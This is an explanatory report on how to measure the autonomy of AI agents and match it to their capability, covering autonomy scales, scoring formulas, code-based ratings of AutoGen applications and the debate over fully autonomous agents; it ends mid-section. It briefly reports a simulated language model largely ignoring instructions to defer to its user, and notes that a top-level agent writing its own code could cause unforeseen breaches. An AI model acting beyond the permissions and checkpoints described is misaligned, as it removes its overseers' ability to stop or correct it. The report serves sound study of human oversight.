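# Measuring the autonomy of AI agents and matching it to what they can do

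## What autonomy means for an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a company database or a payment system, which it uses in repeated steps to pursue a goal. Its autonomy is the degree to which it works in practice without human direction or approval. Businesses run agents that write software, answer customers and file expenses. Some stop for human input at every step, while others run for hours alone. An agent's autonomy depends on the model, the software around it, the rules its owner has set and the habits of its users.

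Researchers do not agree on what counts as an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the disagreement to the 1970s, when the word entered computer science, and finds that it continues among the leading AI companies. OpenAI's definition emphasizes that the system accomplishes tasks independently, while Anthropic's emphasizes that the model directs its own process and tool use. Including independence in the definition makes autonomy harder to measure, because a system that must ask before every step would hardly count as an agent. A definition based on tool use avoids this problem by letting autonomy vary from one agent to the next. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026), a study of millions of interactions with the company's Claude models, uses a definition of this kind.

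### How an agent works

The model takes in text, often with images, and produces text. It handles text as tokens, which are often shorter than a word, and suppliers usually bill by the token. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, passes on results and determines when it stops or asks a person. Many engineers call it the harness. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, distinguishes the harness from the environment (the files, websites and databases in which the agent acts) and from the platform (the product through which a customer gets the agent).

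*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The scaffold combines standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model responds with either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, which is one action, such as running a program or sending an email. The scaffold carries out any tool call, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message without a tool call. The model therefore never operates a tool, such as a payment system, directly. It produces text requesting a tool call, which the scaffold can carry out, refuse or hold for a person to review.

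A turn starts when an agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Bolin notes that one turn can contain hundreds of tool calls. A session is all the turns that belong to one piece of work with one user. Each new prompt includes the history so far, so the model must read more text as a session goes on.

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls a system that combines a model with tools an agent only if the model directs its own steps. If programmers fixed the path in advance, the system is a "workflow". For example, a refund workflow always looks up the order, then the policy, then pays, while a refund agent might look up the order twice and never open the policy.

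Finally, the model can be third-party or self-trained. An outside supplier runs a third-party model, and the business reaches it through the supplier's interface. A self-trained model is one the business has trained itself or fine-tuned, meaning trained further on its own examples. The choice affects who holds the evidence about what the agent does.

### Autonomy, capability and permission

An agent's capability is what it can do in tests, regardless of what the people running it allow in use. Its permission is what they allow it to do without asking them first.

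Suppose a software firm runs two agents. One can rebuild a billing system in an afternoon, but its scaffold holds every tool call until an engineer approves it. The other can do little more than sort incoming email into folders, sometimes incorrectly, but it runs all night unsupervised. The capable agent has low autonomy and the weak one has high autonomy. Swapping their permissions would swap their levels of autonomy without changing their capabilities.

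*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades agents by five roles a user can take, from operator to observer. It argues that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. One of its examples is an agent with only a calculator, which works through sums in the background all day without supervision. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), written at ExxonMobil, points to ordinary employment, where a person who is fully able to do a job alone may still need a signature first.

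A prompt can influence an AI agent's actions without enforcing any limit on them. According to *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a model prompted to act as a research analyst may still be able to construct an order and request its execution. The paper represents capability as the set of all actions the agent could produce given its model, tools and credentials, and authority as a ceiling that a responsible person declares. Adding actions to the set never raises the ceiling. For example, a refund agent might be able to issue refunds of any size but have authority only up to $100, and only a check in the scaffold or the payment system will enforce that limit.

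Definitions differ on whether autonomy belongs to the agent or to its deployment. Feng and colleagues define it as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user, so in principle it could be determined before release. Anthropic treats it as a feature of a deployment that emerges from the model's behaviour, the user's supervision and the product's design, so it has to be observed in use. Anthropic's view seems safer for measurement, since two customers can buy the same agent and one will approve each action by hand while the other switches on automatic approval. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a usable test: an agent with low autonomy pauses for approval at frequent checkpoints, and one with high autonomy both decides and executes.

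Autonomy and capability can vary separately, but a sensible owner would still consider one when setting the other. Zheng and colleagues assess capability first and use it to cap the autonomy a business may grant. Below the cap, the choice depends on the possible harm, whether anyone can undo the action, and who is responsible for it. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) also limit what the agent can see and change. People catch fewer errors when fewer of them are involved, so an agent that works alone should have less access. They consider two kinds of agent workable in a public office: one that updates official records only when an official triggers each step, and one that scans new legislation around the clock but cannot write to any record. An agent that updates official records without an official triggering each step is a harder case.

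### The log of one refund

In a hypothetical online shop, a customer writes that a $180 blender arrived with a cracked jug and asks for a refund. The shop's agent takes the case, with a support clerk on hand. The scaffold requires the clerk to approve any refund above $100. This follows the advice in OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* that large refunds should trigger human oversight until confidence in the agent has grown. If a request for approval counts as asking, the session has four turns.

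| Turn | What the agent did | Tool calls | Agent's working time | How the turn ended | Clerk's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looked up the order, the payment, the delivery record, the customer's history and the refund policy | 5 | 70 s | Asked whether the crack counts as damage in transit | 60 s |
| 2 | Looked up the courier's claim rules, the stock of spare jugs and the gift card that covered part of the price | 3 | 30 s | Asked whether to replace the expired gift card with store credit | 40 s |
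| 3 | Calculated the amounts, checked for earlier refunds, drafted the refund, drafted the reply | 4 | 50 s | Requested approval for the refund | 80 s |
| 4 | Issued the refund and sent the reply | 2 | 30 s | Finished | 0 s |
| Whole session | | 14 | 3 min | Two questions, one approval | 3 min |

Six minutes passed from start to finish, and the model use cost $0.60. How autonomous was the agent?

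The agent was very autonomous if we count tool calls, since 13 of the 14 (93%) went ahead without anyone's approval. But nearly all of those were look-ups and drafts. Only two calls, the refund and the reply, had any effect outside the shop, and the clerk approved the refund, so the agent acted on its own in half of the actions that had consequences.

The stops are just as hard to interpret. Safin and Balta distinguish a checkpoint, which halts the work at a fixed step however well it is going, from an escalation, where the agent itself stops because it has reached the limit of what it can resolve. The approval was a checkpoint, so any model in that scaffold would have had to stop there. The two questions were escalations, and a different model might have asked neither, either because it understood the policy better or because it guessed. Both would look like a gain in autonomy, but the shop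 would be worse off if the model had guessed.

The agent's longest unbroken turn lasted 70 seconds, which suggests it had little independence. The six minutes of elapsed time reflect the clerk's availability more than the agent's autonomy, since the same session would have taken an hour if the clerk had been at lunch. Longer turns don't always mean more independence either. Anthropic calls turn duration an imperfect proxy for autonomy, partly because a more capable model can finish the same work sooner.

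A person was busy for three minutes of the six-minute session, or half of it. If the clerk would have needed 12 minutes to handle the whole refund by hand, those three minutes are only a quarter of the original labour. The first fraction measures how closely a person accompanied the agent, and the second measures how much of the clerk's work remained.

We can infer almost nothing about autonomy from the $0.60 spent on the model, because a run with an approval at every step would have used about the same amount of model time. The $0.60 does matter for the budget, though the clerk's three minutes cost two and a half times as much ($1.50 at $30 an hour).

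If the shop raises its approval limit to $200 and changes nothing else, the session shrinks to three turns, the clerk's time to 100 seconds and the elapsed time to four minutes and 40 seconds. The agent has become more autonomous but no more capable. None of the six figures in either version shows whether the customer should have had the refund.

### Who needs a measure

A developer has to decide when the agent should stop and ask, which requires knowing how much help it needs to get the work right. The business that buys or runs the agent has to decide which actions to allow. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes settings for individual actions (always allow, needs approval, block), so a user might let the agent read a calendar freely but not send an invitation. Zheng and colleagues say an agent should not run at a higher level of autonomy than the organisation is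 prepared to be accountable for.

Users have a simpler need, to know when to pay attention, but many do not know. Lassiter and Bent report a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent, and hesitated to give it instructions because they could not tell how much it would do.

Insurers have to price the risks of agent autonomy. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites one survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, and another in which only one in five businesses reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different people and different questions, so the gap is suggestive at best. The lead author's firm insures agents, and *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes) reports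 that some in the industry think the warnings are overstated for that reason. Still, it is hard to assign responsibility when an agent causes a loss. The customer may blame the developer, and the developer may reply that the customer gave the agent too much access. Only a record of the agent's permissions could show which of them is right.

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, argue that an insurer cannot set a price from the model alone, because the same model can be harmless in a test environment and catastrophic in a regulated financial process. They base the price on the customer, the task and the log of actions together. On a simulated portfolio, this cut the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569. No history of real claims exists yet, so they generated the losses from their own rules, and I would not read the figure as a forecast of what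 an insurer would save.

Liu recommends that, before an agent goes into service, regulators and public buyers ask for documentation of the scaffold, including which tools it offers, which actions need approval and how a person can interrupt it. Liu also recommends that they evaluate the model and scaffold together. In one early result, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 48.1% on a set of programming exercises by itself and 95.1% inside an agent loop, so a regulator who had tested only the model would have badly underestimated the agent.

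### What each kind of evidence can answer

Reading the agent's code can show what its designers intended. In the shop's case, the code would reveal the $100 rule before the agent had handled any refunds, but not the two questions, because no line of the scaffold schedules them. Feng and colleagues likewise object that judging autonomy from code alone misses the interaction between user and agent.

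Controlled tests show what an agent can do. The shop could give its agent a few hundred old cases with known outcomes and no clerk to help. Such results are often expressed as a time horizon, which is the length of task an agent can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a human expert would need, so it reflects the difficulty of the work. The agent itself may take much less or much more time.

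Resource use is measured by the tokens, money, computing, elapsed time and human attention that one task consumes. Evidence of what happens in use comes from logs, preferably thousands of them. If the model comes from a third party, the shop can see its whole session but not how the supplier trained the model. The supplier sees the requests but may be unable to link them into sessions. Anthropic, for example, has no reliable way to do this for its outside customers, and a person may later review the work of an agent that appears to act alone in its data.

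The remaining question is whether people's trust in the agent is calibrated, meaning that they rely on it when it is right and not when it is wrong. Over-reliance is accepting its wrong work, and under-reliance is rejecting or redoing its correct work. The clerk in the example spent 80 seconds on the approval. The clerk may have compared the photograph, the policy and the amount, or may have answered another customer and then clicked. The log would contain the same approval either way. To tell the difference, the shop would have to find out independently which proposed refunds were wrong, then check whether its clerks had stopped those and approved the others.

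## Scales that define levels of autonomy

Since the 1970s, engineers have divided the range between full human control and full automation into numbered levels. The main scales for AI agents differ in what changes from one level to the next, so the same agent can rank low on one scale and high on another.

### The older scales

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied underwater vehicles and robot arms that a person operates from a distance. Their ten-level scale is based on how a person and a computer divide up a decision. At the lowest level, the person does everything. At progressively higher levels, the computer lists options, recommends one, acts if the person approves, or acts and reports afterwards. At the highest level, it decides and acts without consulting anyone.

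Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) restated the ten levels in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* and added that one system can have different levels for different functions. For example, a submarine's computer might gather and sort sonar data by itself while a person chooses the course.

The best-known scale today is for cars and comes from the engineering body SAE International. It defines levels by who is expected to do each part of the driving and who must take over when something goes wrong. In the September 2026 revision of SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, a Level 2 car assists with both steering and speed, but the driver must supervise continually. A Level 3 car drives itself under defined conditions, but a person must take over when alerted. A Level 4 car doesn't need anyone to take over under those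 conditions, and a Level 5 car can drive wherever a human could.

SAE assigns these roles by the car's design, not by what people do, so a driver who stops watching the road still counts as the driver. Likewise, a clerk who approves an AI agent's refunds without reading them is still an approver, and the agent's level stays the same even though nobody is checking its work. SAE also states that the document is not a safety standard, so a car at a higher level does more of the driving but doesn't necessarily drive better.

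### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the user's role. The user is whoever made the request, whether a person or another AI agent. The table lists the levels, with example products as they stood in June 2025.

| Level | User's role | Who plans | When the user gets involved | Controls the agent must offer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user | At every action, by requesting or approving it | User-managed planning; no action without a request or approval | Microsoft Copilot |
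| L2 | Collaborator | Both | At any time, including by editing or taking over the agent's work | Handover in both directions; a shared view of progress | OpenAI Operator |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent, with feedback | When the agent wants expertise or preferences | Ways to give detailed feedback, not just a yes or no | Gemini Deep Research |
| L4 | Approver | The agent | When the agent is stuck or wants to do something consequential | Approval requests, with conditions the user can set | Devin |
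| L5 | Observer | The agent | Never, apart from reading the log | An emergency off switch | Voyager |

In one hypothetical example, a user asks the same agent, set to each level in turn, for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022. At L1 the user does the research, and the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on demand. At L2 the agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it and keeps some of the work, such as analysing the data. The L3 agent does most of the work but checks its references with the user and asks which areas to explore further. The L4 agent shows its plan without waiting for comments, and interrupts the user only for something like a missing password. The L5 agent returns a finished report.

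L3 and L4 are easy to confuse because the agent asks questions at both. An L3 agent might ask what a report should look like, while an L4 agent picks a format and asks the user to confirm it. L4 therefore suits work with many small decisions where mistakes do little harm. L1 suits expert work where mistakes do serious harm, and L2 suits people who want to keep practising a skill.

An L5 agent works without the user's help and gives the user no way to provide any. An agent that runs all night but would respond to a message from its user doesn't fit this definition, and it doesn't fit L4 well either if it never asks for approval. An OECD scale, which Lassiter and Bent reproduce, has a level for this case, in which the system acts on its own unless a person steps in to stop it.

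Companies have started to use the five levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), for example, adopts them and calls for stricter governance at each higher level.

### One coding agent on three scales

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the SAE levels to AI agents in general. Its levels measure how much of the work an agent can do without oversight from its principal, the person or group it acts for. At A.0 the agent can act only as the principal dictates. At A.1 it can do a single task by itself, and at A.2 a range of tasks, with the principal ready to take control at any moment. At A.3 it does most tasks independently but needs input on critical decisions. At A.4 it does everything in certain circumstances, and the principal oversees it in all others. At A.5 it does everything without oversight or control.

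Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a third kind of scale in 2023, based on the role of the AI. As Lassiter and Bent summarise it, the AI can be a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert or an agent. These names can be confusing because "consultant" refers to the AI at level 2 of this scale but to the user at L3 of the previous one, and "agent" here means only a fully autonomous system.

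Suppose a software firm has an agent that fixes bugs. It plans each repair, edits the code, runs the tests and submits the change. The firm can choose between three settings:

- **Ask always.** The scaffold holds every tool call until an engineer approves it.
- **Ask to merge.** The agent works freely on a private copy of the code, but an engineer must approve the change before it goes into the product.
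- **Never ask.** The agent merges any change that passes the tests. The engineer can send it a message or stop it, but doesn't have to do anything.

| Setting | User's role | Work done without oversight | AI's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask always | L1 by its approvals, L4 by its planning | A.0 or A.1 | 4 (expert) |
| Ask to merge | L4 | A.3 | 4 (expert) |
| Never ask | Between L4 and L5 | A.4 | 5 (agent) |

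These placements take judgment, and another reader might move one up or down a level. The biggest disagreement is over "ask always". The user of an L1 agent both makes the plan and approves each action, but an "ask always" agent makes its own plan and still needs approval for everything. It counts as an expert on the third scale because it leads the work, even though it does almost nothing without oversight.

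Moving from "ask always" to "ask to merge" could cut the engineer's interruptions from dozens to one. The level based on the AI's role doesn't change, so it would be a poor guide for a firm choosing between the two settings. The level based on oversight rises by at least two, but that level depends on how one counts tasks, as the refund example showed.

### Finding the least help an agent needs

To turn their levels into a measurement, Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation". It looks for the smallest amount of user involvement with which the agent still succeeds. The tester chooses a set of tasks and a pass mark, then works through three steps:

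1. Run the agent with no help. If it reaches the pass mark on all the main tasks, it is an L5 agent.
2. If it falls short, run it again with a standby user who only approves or rejects its actions, as at L4. If it still falls short, let the user give advice and preferences as well, as at L3, and so on down the scale. The user records every contribution.
3. Once the agent reaches the pass mark, use those records to decide which level describes the help it needed.

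Suppose the coding agent gets 100 old bugs and a pass mark of 90. It fixes 72 alone, 83 with approvals and rejections, and 92 when an engineer also answers its questions. That makes it an L3 agent, but it would be L4 with a pass mark of 80 and L5 with a pass mark of 70. A level from this test therefore means little unless the tester also reports the pass mark and the tasks.

The test is also expensive, because it takes five rounds to establish that an agent belongs at L1. Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the tester expects and moving up or down from there. They also allow another AI agent to play the user, which would be cheaper than hiring engineers. The result would then depend on how well that agent plays the user, because a user who rejects every bad change is doing part of the work.

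Another limitation is that the test measures how well an agent performs, while the researchers define autonomy as a matter of design. The unsupervised email-sorting agent from the previous section might well fail the first round and get a low level, although its actual autonomy is high. A better model in the same scaffold could also raise an agent's level without any change in its design. The test is more useful for finding the highest level at which an agent would still do acceptable work. That suits the autonomy certificates they propose, which would set a maximum level.

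### A score from the agent's own tasks

Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, replace levels with a number between 0 and 1, which a company can calculate while the agent is in use. They count tasks, meaning the units of work into which an agent breaks down a goal. The score has two parts. Initiative is how much of the work the agent came up with itself, and decision control is how far the work depended on someone else's decisions:

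Initiative rate = tasks the agent created ÷ all tasks

Consultation rate = tasks that required consultation ÷ all tasks

Autonomy score = w₁ × initiative rate + w₂ × (1 − consultation rate)

The weights w₁ and w₂ can't be negative and must add up to 1. A company that cares most about keeping people in charge of decisions would give more weight to the second part.

Suppose the coding agent's log shows 20 tasks. The engineer assigned two and the agent created the other 18, so the initiative rate is 0.9. The agent consulted the engineer on 12 of the 20, so the consultation rate is 0.6 and the value for decision control is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. With equal weights, the score is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65. The score falls to 0.50 if the company puts 80% of the weight on decision control, and rises to 0.80 if it puts 80% on initiative. Two companies can compare scores only if they use the same weights.

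The score also depends on how finely the agent divides its work. Suppose it splits the same work into 40 smaller tasks, and the engineer still assigns two and answers questions on 12. The initiative rate becomes 0.95 and the consultation rate 0.3, so with equal weights the score rises from 0.65 to about 0.83, even though the engineer has made the same decisions as before. A company that tracked this score over time could mistake a change in how the agent divides its work for a change in its autonomy.

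Trumpler and colleagues tried the score on the beer distribution game, a classic simulation in which a factory, a distributor, a wholesaler and a retailer order stock without knowing future demand. A language model ran all four companies. The researchers varied one company's instructions at a time across five levels, from leaving every decision to the user to working with no user input, and kept the other three companies at the middle level. They ran the game 12 times for each company at each level, for a total of 240 runs.

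The scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.97 but averaged 0.83, with few at the low end. Evidently, instructions to defer to the user had a limited effect, and the researchers acknowledge that prompts may not fully control autonomy. Higher scores went with lower costs for the distributor and higher costs for the retailer. The results for the factory and the wholesaler were too noisy to show an effect.

It would be unwise to set a real agent's autonomy on the basis of these results, because the simulated user was a simple function that approved every request, so consulting it could never prevent a bad order. A manager who sometimes refused might have led to very different costs. The experiment is better evidence that autonomy and performance differ. A typical autonomy score was 0.83, yet the retailer filled only 29% of its orders on average, against a target of 95% in its instructions. That target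 was hard to reach because the starting stock was small and deliveries took at least four weeks.

### Is autonomy independent of capability?

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's autonomy is separate from its capability, and in their research example only the arrangement with the user changes from one level to the next. Trumpler and colleagues call the two "orthogonal" and cite the weak link between score and cost in their simulation. But their experiment can't show whether capability affects autonomy, because it varied the instructions and not the model. Testing that would require running stronger and weaker models under the same instructions.

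Other researchers build capability into the levels themselves. Morris and colleagues suggest that higher levels of autonomy become achievable as AI systems improve. *Empowering Biomedical Discovery with AI Agents* (2024) goes further and requires an agent to show the capabilities for a given level in every area of scientific work. An agent that can run experiments at Level 3 but form hypotheses only at Level 2 is a Level 2 agent. This rule is sensible for deciding whether an agent is capable enough to leave alone, but it would be a misleading measure of autonomy, because a laboratory could leave a Level 2 agent alone anyway.

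Both sides are partly right. Developers can choose how much autonomy to give an agent, but its capability limits which of those choices will work well. A weak agent can have as much autonomy as a strong one, but it will do worse work. Even the lower levels require some skill from the agent. An L3 agent has to recognise when the user knows something it doesn't, and an L4 agent has to recognise which actions are consequential. An agent that can't do this will either ask the user a stream of trivial questions or give no warning before a serious mistake.

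### What a single number leaves out

A level or score combines several things that can change separately. One is how long the agent works between interruptions. Lassiter and Bent list two ways to calculate how often people intervene, per task and per step. If a person intervenes once in a 200-step task, the rate is 100% per task but 0.5% per step, so the same agent can appear constantly supervised or almost unsupervised.

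An autonomy score doesn't capture the range of actions available to an agent. Two agents might both score 0.8, but one labels photographs and the other moves money between accounts. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel address this by rating autonomy separately from three other properties: efficacy (how much the agent can affect its environment), the complexity of its goals, and the generality of its skills. They rate efficacy on a grid that combines the agent's degree of control with the kind of environment it acts in. An agent with limited control over physical objects gets the same rating, E.3, as one with moderate control that acts only through human intermediaries.

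The grid classifies environments as simulated, mediated by people, or physical, which leaves no clear category for many business agents. An agent that issues refunds through a payment system, for example, affects the real world without a human intermediary or contact with a physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the grid as initial guidance that needs refinement, and a category for live software systems would be an obvious addition.

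Trumpler and colleagues also point out that delegated authority is a separate matter. If the shop from the previous section raised its refund limit from $100 to $10,000, the agent's score would hardly change in a month when every claim was small, but the shop would have taken on a much larger risk.

A single number can help track one agent over time if its tasks, tools and weights stay the same. A sudden rise would at least give the company a reason to check the logs. For comparing different agents, a short profile would be more informative. It would list the level for each type of action, the longest stretch of work without a person, and the largest commitment the agent can make alone. The SAE levels already work somewhat like this because they apply to whichever feature is engaged, so the same car can operate at different levels on the same trip.

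### Should anyone build the top level?

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that the risks to people grow as users give up more control. Its five-level scale ranks systems by how much the model controls what the program does. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the next three levels, the model chooses between paths, then which tools to run, then whether to continue. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

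"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" considers how increasing autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy, safety and efficiency. Some of the effects are mixed. For example, more autonomy can make an agent more helpful and efficient, as long as it is accurate. According to the paper, the risks to privacy, safety and security grow with autonomy. It opposes the top level because of the security risk. At the four lower levels, developers control what code the agent can use, so they can block it from contacting outsiders. A top-level agent writes and runs its own code, so it could create a breach that the developers never foresaw.

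They also point to a false alarm in 1980, when US computer systems reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The researchers conclude that they "find no clear benefit of fully autonomous AI agents".

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as fully autonomous. The top level in the paper's table covers any model that creates and executes new code. The coding agent described above does this in all three settings, even when an engineer approves every command. Elsewhere the paper defines full autonomy more narrowly, as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". The argument is much more convincing with the narrower definition, because with the broader one it would rule out an agent that writes a test and runs it on a private copy of the code, which poses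 little danger.

The evidence is also better at showing that risk rises with autonomy than at showing how much it rises. Mitchell and colleagues reviewed research, products and news reports, but did not count how often agents at each level cause harm. The missile example shows how dangerous it would be to remove people from decisions about nuclear war. It is much weaker evidence about agents that sort email, because the harm depends on what an agent can affect as well as on how independently it acts.

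Supporters of full autonomy reply that such systems could compensate for human error, help us understand human intelligence, or help solve problems like climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues answer that even an artificial general intelligence should remain under some human control. This seems largely right, since none of those benefits obviously requires removing every way for people to intervene. An agent could search for new materials for weeks without help while a user remained able to redirect it.

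Feng and colleagues make a more limited case for the top level, L5. They accept that its risks may outweigh its benefits in most cases, but see two possible exceptions: work so complex that users would introduce errors by getting involved, and closed environments, such as simulations, where mistakes can't affect the outside world. Their example of an L5 agent is Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel similarly consider full autonomy undesirable unless the system's effects are wholly contained, its capabilities are limited, and it is robustly aligned, meaning that it reliably does what people intend.

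The exception for closed environments is easier to defend than the one for complex work. A developer can test, at least to some extent, whether a simulation is sealed off. With complex work, users who can't understand it well enough to contribute may also be unable to tell when to press the off switch. Evidence that users' interventions make the results worse on average would justify asking them less often, but it wouldn't justify removing their ability to intervene, which might matter only once in a thousand runs.

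## Judging autonomy from an agent's code

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring an agent from its scaffold's code without running it. The code can reveal the agent's designed limits, such as which tools it has, where it runs and when it must ask a person. Without this method, a tester may have to run an agent five times to find out how much help it needs, and an agent with real access can do damage during the test. Reading the code avoids both problems, works before release, and costs little enough to repeat for every new version. Feng and colleagues accept it as a preliminary check.

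Cihon and colleagues developed the method on AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents. It provides ready-made scaffold code that developers adapt to their own products. AutoGen applications often contain several agents that message each other, with one dealing with the user.

### Five attributes

The method gives an agent five scores. Two are for impact, or what the agent could do to the world around it, and three are for oversight, or how far people can monitor and direct it.

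| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions (impact) | Conversation only | Ready-made tools for specific actions | Can run code, so can take arbitrary actions |
| Environment (impact) | Limits on internet access, memory and computing | Runs in a container, so can't directly alter the machine it runs on | Access to both the internet and the machine |
| Orchestration (oversight) | Developers fix the order of the agents' interactions | Flexible, but with a limit on the number of interactions | No limit |
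| Human in the loop (oversight) | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user |
| Observability (oversight) | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

A container is software that separates a program from the rest of the computer. It protects the computer more than the outside world, because an AutoGen agent running in a container can still reach the internet by default.

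For each attribute, the rater searches the code for particular settings. For example, if the developer has switched off code execution, the agent gets a lower or middle mark for actions. If the code doesn't limit the number of rounds in a group conversation, the agent gets a higher mark for orchestration.

The two impact marks don't measure autonomy itself, because an agent that can run any code might still need approval for every command. The impact marks are useful for judging risk, though, and Cihon and colleagues report all five marks separately, so readers can ignore any that aren't relevant to their question.

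### One setting, three marks

The mark for "human in the loop" depends on an AutoGen setting called `human_input_mode`, which has three values. AutoGen's tutorial demonstrates them with a game in which one agent is given the number 53 and the other player has to guess it.

- **Never.** The agents play alone. The guesser tries 50, 75, 63, 57, 54, 52 and finally 53, at which point a stopping rule ends the game. This value gets the higher mark.
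- **Terminate.** The agent asks a person only when it reaches a stopping condition. In the tutorial, the agent with the number can answer one guess before it has to ask. The person can then answer the next guess, let the agent answer it, or end the game. In the example run, the agent answered three of the six wrong guesses and the person answered the other three. This value gets the middle mark.
- **Always.** The agent asks for input every time it receives a message. The person can reply, end the conversation, or skip the request and let the agent reply automatically. This value gets the lower mark.

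Suppose the software firm builds its bug-fixing agent on AutoGen. The agent can run code in a container with web access, its conversations are limited to 20 rounds, and it keeps logs. It scores "higher" for actions and "middle" for environment, orchestration and observability. Changing the human input setting from "always" to "never" moves its human-in-the-loop score from "lower" to "higher" and doesn't affect the other four.

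The change in practice could be much smaller. An engineer who skips every request for input under "always" supervises the agent no more than under "never", yet the code would still get the lower mark. The agent might even run for longer under "always", because AutoGen then ignores the limit on consecutive automatic replies.

Developers often leave such settings out, so the rater also has to know the defaults. In AG2, an offshoot of AutoGen, the agent that represents the user defaults to "always" and can run code, according to AG2's *UserProxyAgent* page. The basic agent defaults to "terminate" and can't run code. The scoring rule for actions assigns the higher mark unless code execution is explicitly off, so a rater who applied it literally would overrate a basic AG2 agent.

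### The pilot

Three researchers scored ten AutoGen applications and then agreed on a consensus mark for each attribute. Five of the applications were the most popular projects that depended on AutoGen, and the other five were ones the researchers considered significant. The table shows how many applications received each mark and gives kappa, a measure of how well the researchers agreed.

| Attribute | Lower | Middle | Higher | Kappa |
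|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0.30 |
| Environment | 1 | 2 | 7 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0.65 |
| Observability | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.47 |

Five of the ten got the higher mark for all three of actions, environment and human in the loop, so they could run arbitrary code with access to the internet and the machine without consulting anyone. Some of these five are platforms on which users build their own agents, so their marks describe what the platform allows more than what any one agent does.

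Most applications kept AutoGen's default settings for oversight, so the makers of a framework could change the autonomy of many agents at once by changing a default. One exception was Composio, which consistently overrode the default that runs code inside a container.

### How well the raters agreed

Raters who marked at random would still agree some of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

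Cihon and colleagues measured agreement between raters with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. A kappa of 0 means the raters agreed no more than chance would predict, and 1 means they always agreed. The pilot's overall kappa was 0.64. *Between the Commits* (2026) notes that researchers conventionally describe 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial agreement", which puts the pilot near the bottom of that range.

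The raters had trouble with actions because AutoGen's settings don't cover everything an application can do. Developers can write their own tools or add a second framework, and the rater has to find these in the rest of the code. For observability, the raters found it hard to distinguish developers' debugging logs from information that lets a user follow what the agent is doing.

The kappa of 0.30 for actions probably makes the raters look worse than they were. Eight of the ten applications ended up with one mark and two with another. Two raters marking at random in those proportions would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), so a kappa of 0.30 would correspond to actual agreement of about 78%. The same calculation gives about 80% for orchestration, where the marks were more spread out. The raters may therefore have agreed nearly as often about actions, but because the applications varied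 so little, agreement was weaker evidence that the raters could tell them apart. This lack of variety doesn't explain the result for observability, where the marks split evenly and the calculation gives about 74%.

All these figures are rough because the pilot was small. One rater changing one mark could move the kappa for actions by about 0.2.

### Later studies at a larger scale

Researchers have since examined the code or configuration of thousands of projects. Much of this work concerns coding agents, whose users often keep the agents' settings in files alongside their own code. *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) identified eight ways of configuring five such agents across 2,853 repositories (stores of a project's code). *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (2026) extended that work to 4,738 repositories and published the configuration files.

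In the most direct follow-up to the pilot, *How are AI agents used?*, one of the pilot's co-authors (Stein, 2026) had an AI model classify 177,436 published tools for agents from their descriptions. Human validators agreed well with the model about whether a tool reads data, reasons or takes action (kappa 0.7), but poorly about whether it works in a constrained or an open environment (0.3). In the pilot, actions were harder to judge than the environment. But the pilot asked about everything an application could do, which is harder to work out than whether one tool sends emails or only reads them. The pilot's low figure for actions therefore seems to come partly from how it framed the question.

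Stein's study covers only the impact half of the method. Stein found that tools for taking action rose from 27% to 65% of downloads between November 2024 and February 2026. This rise doesn't show that agents became more autonomous, because Stein attributes an agent's autonomy to its configuration, not its tools.

Three other studies looked for controls on what agents may do, and their results seem contradictory at first:

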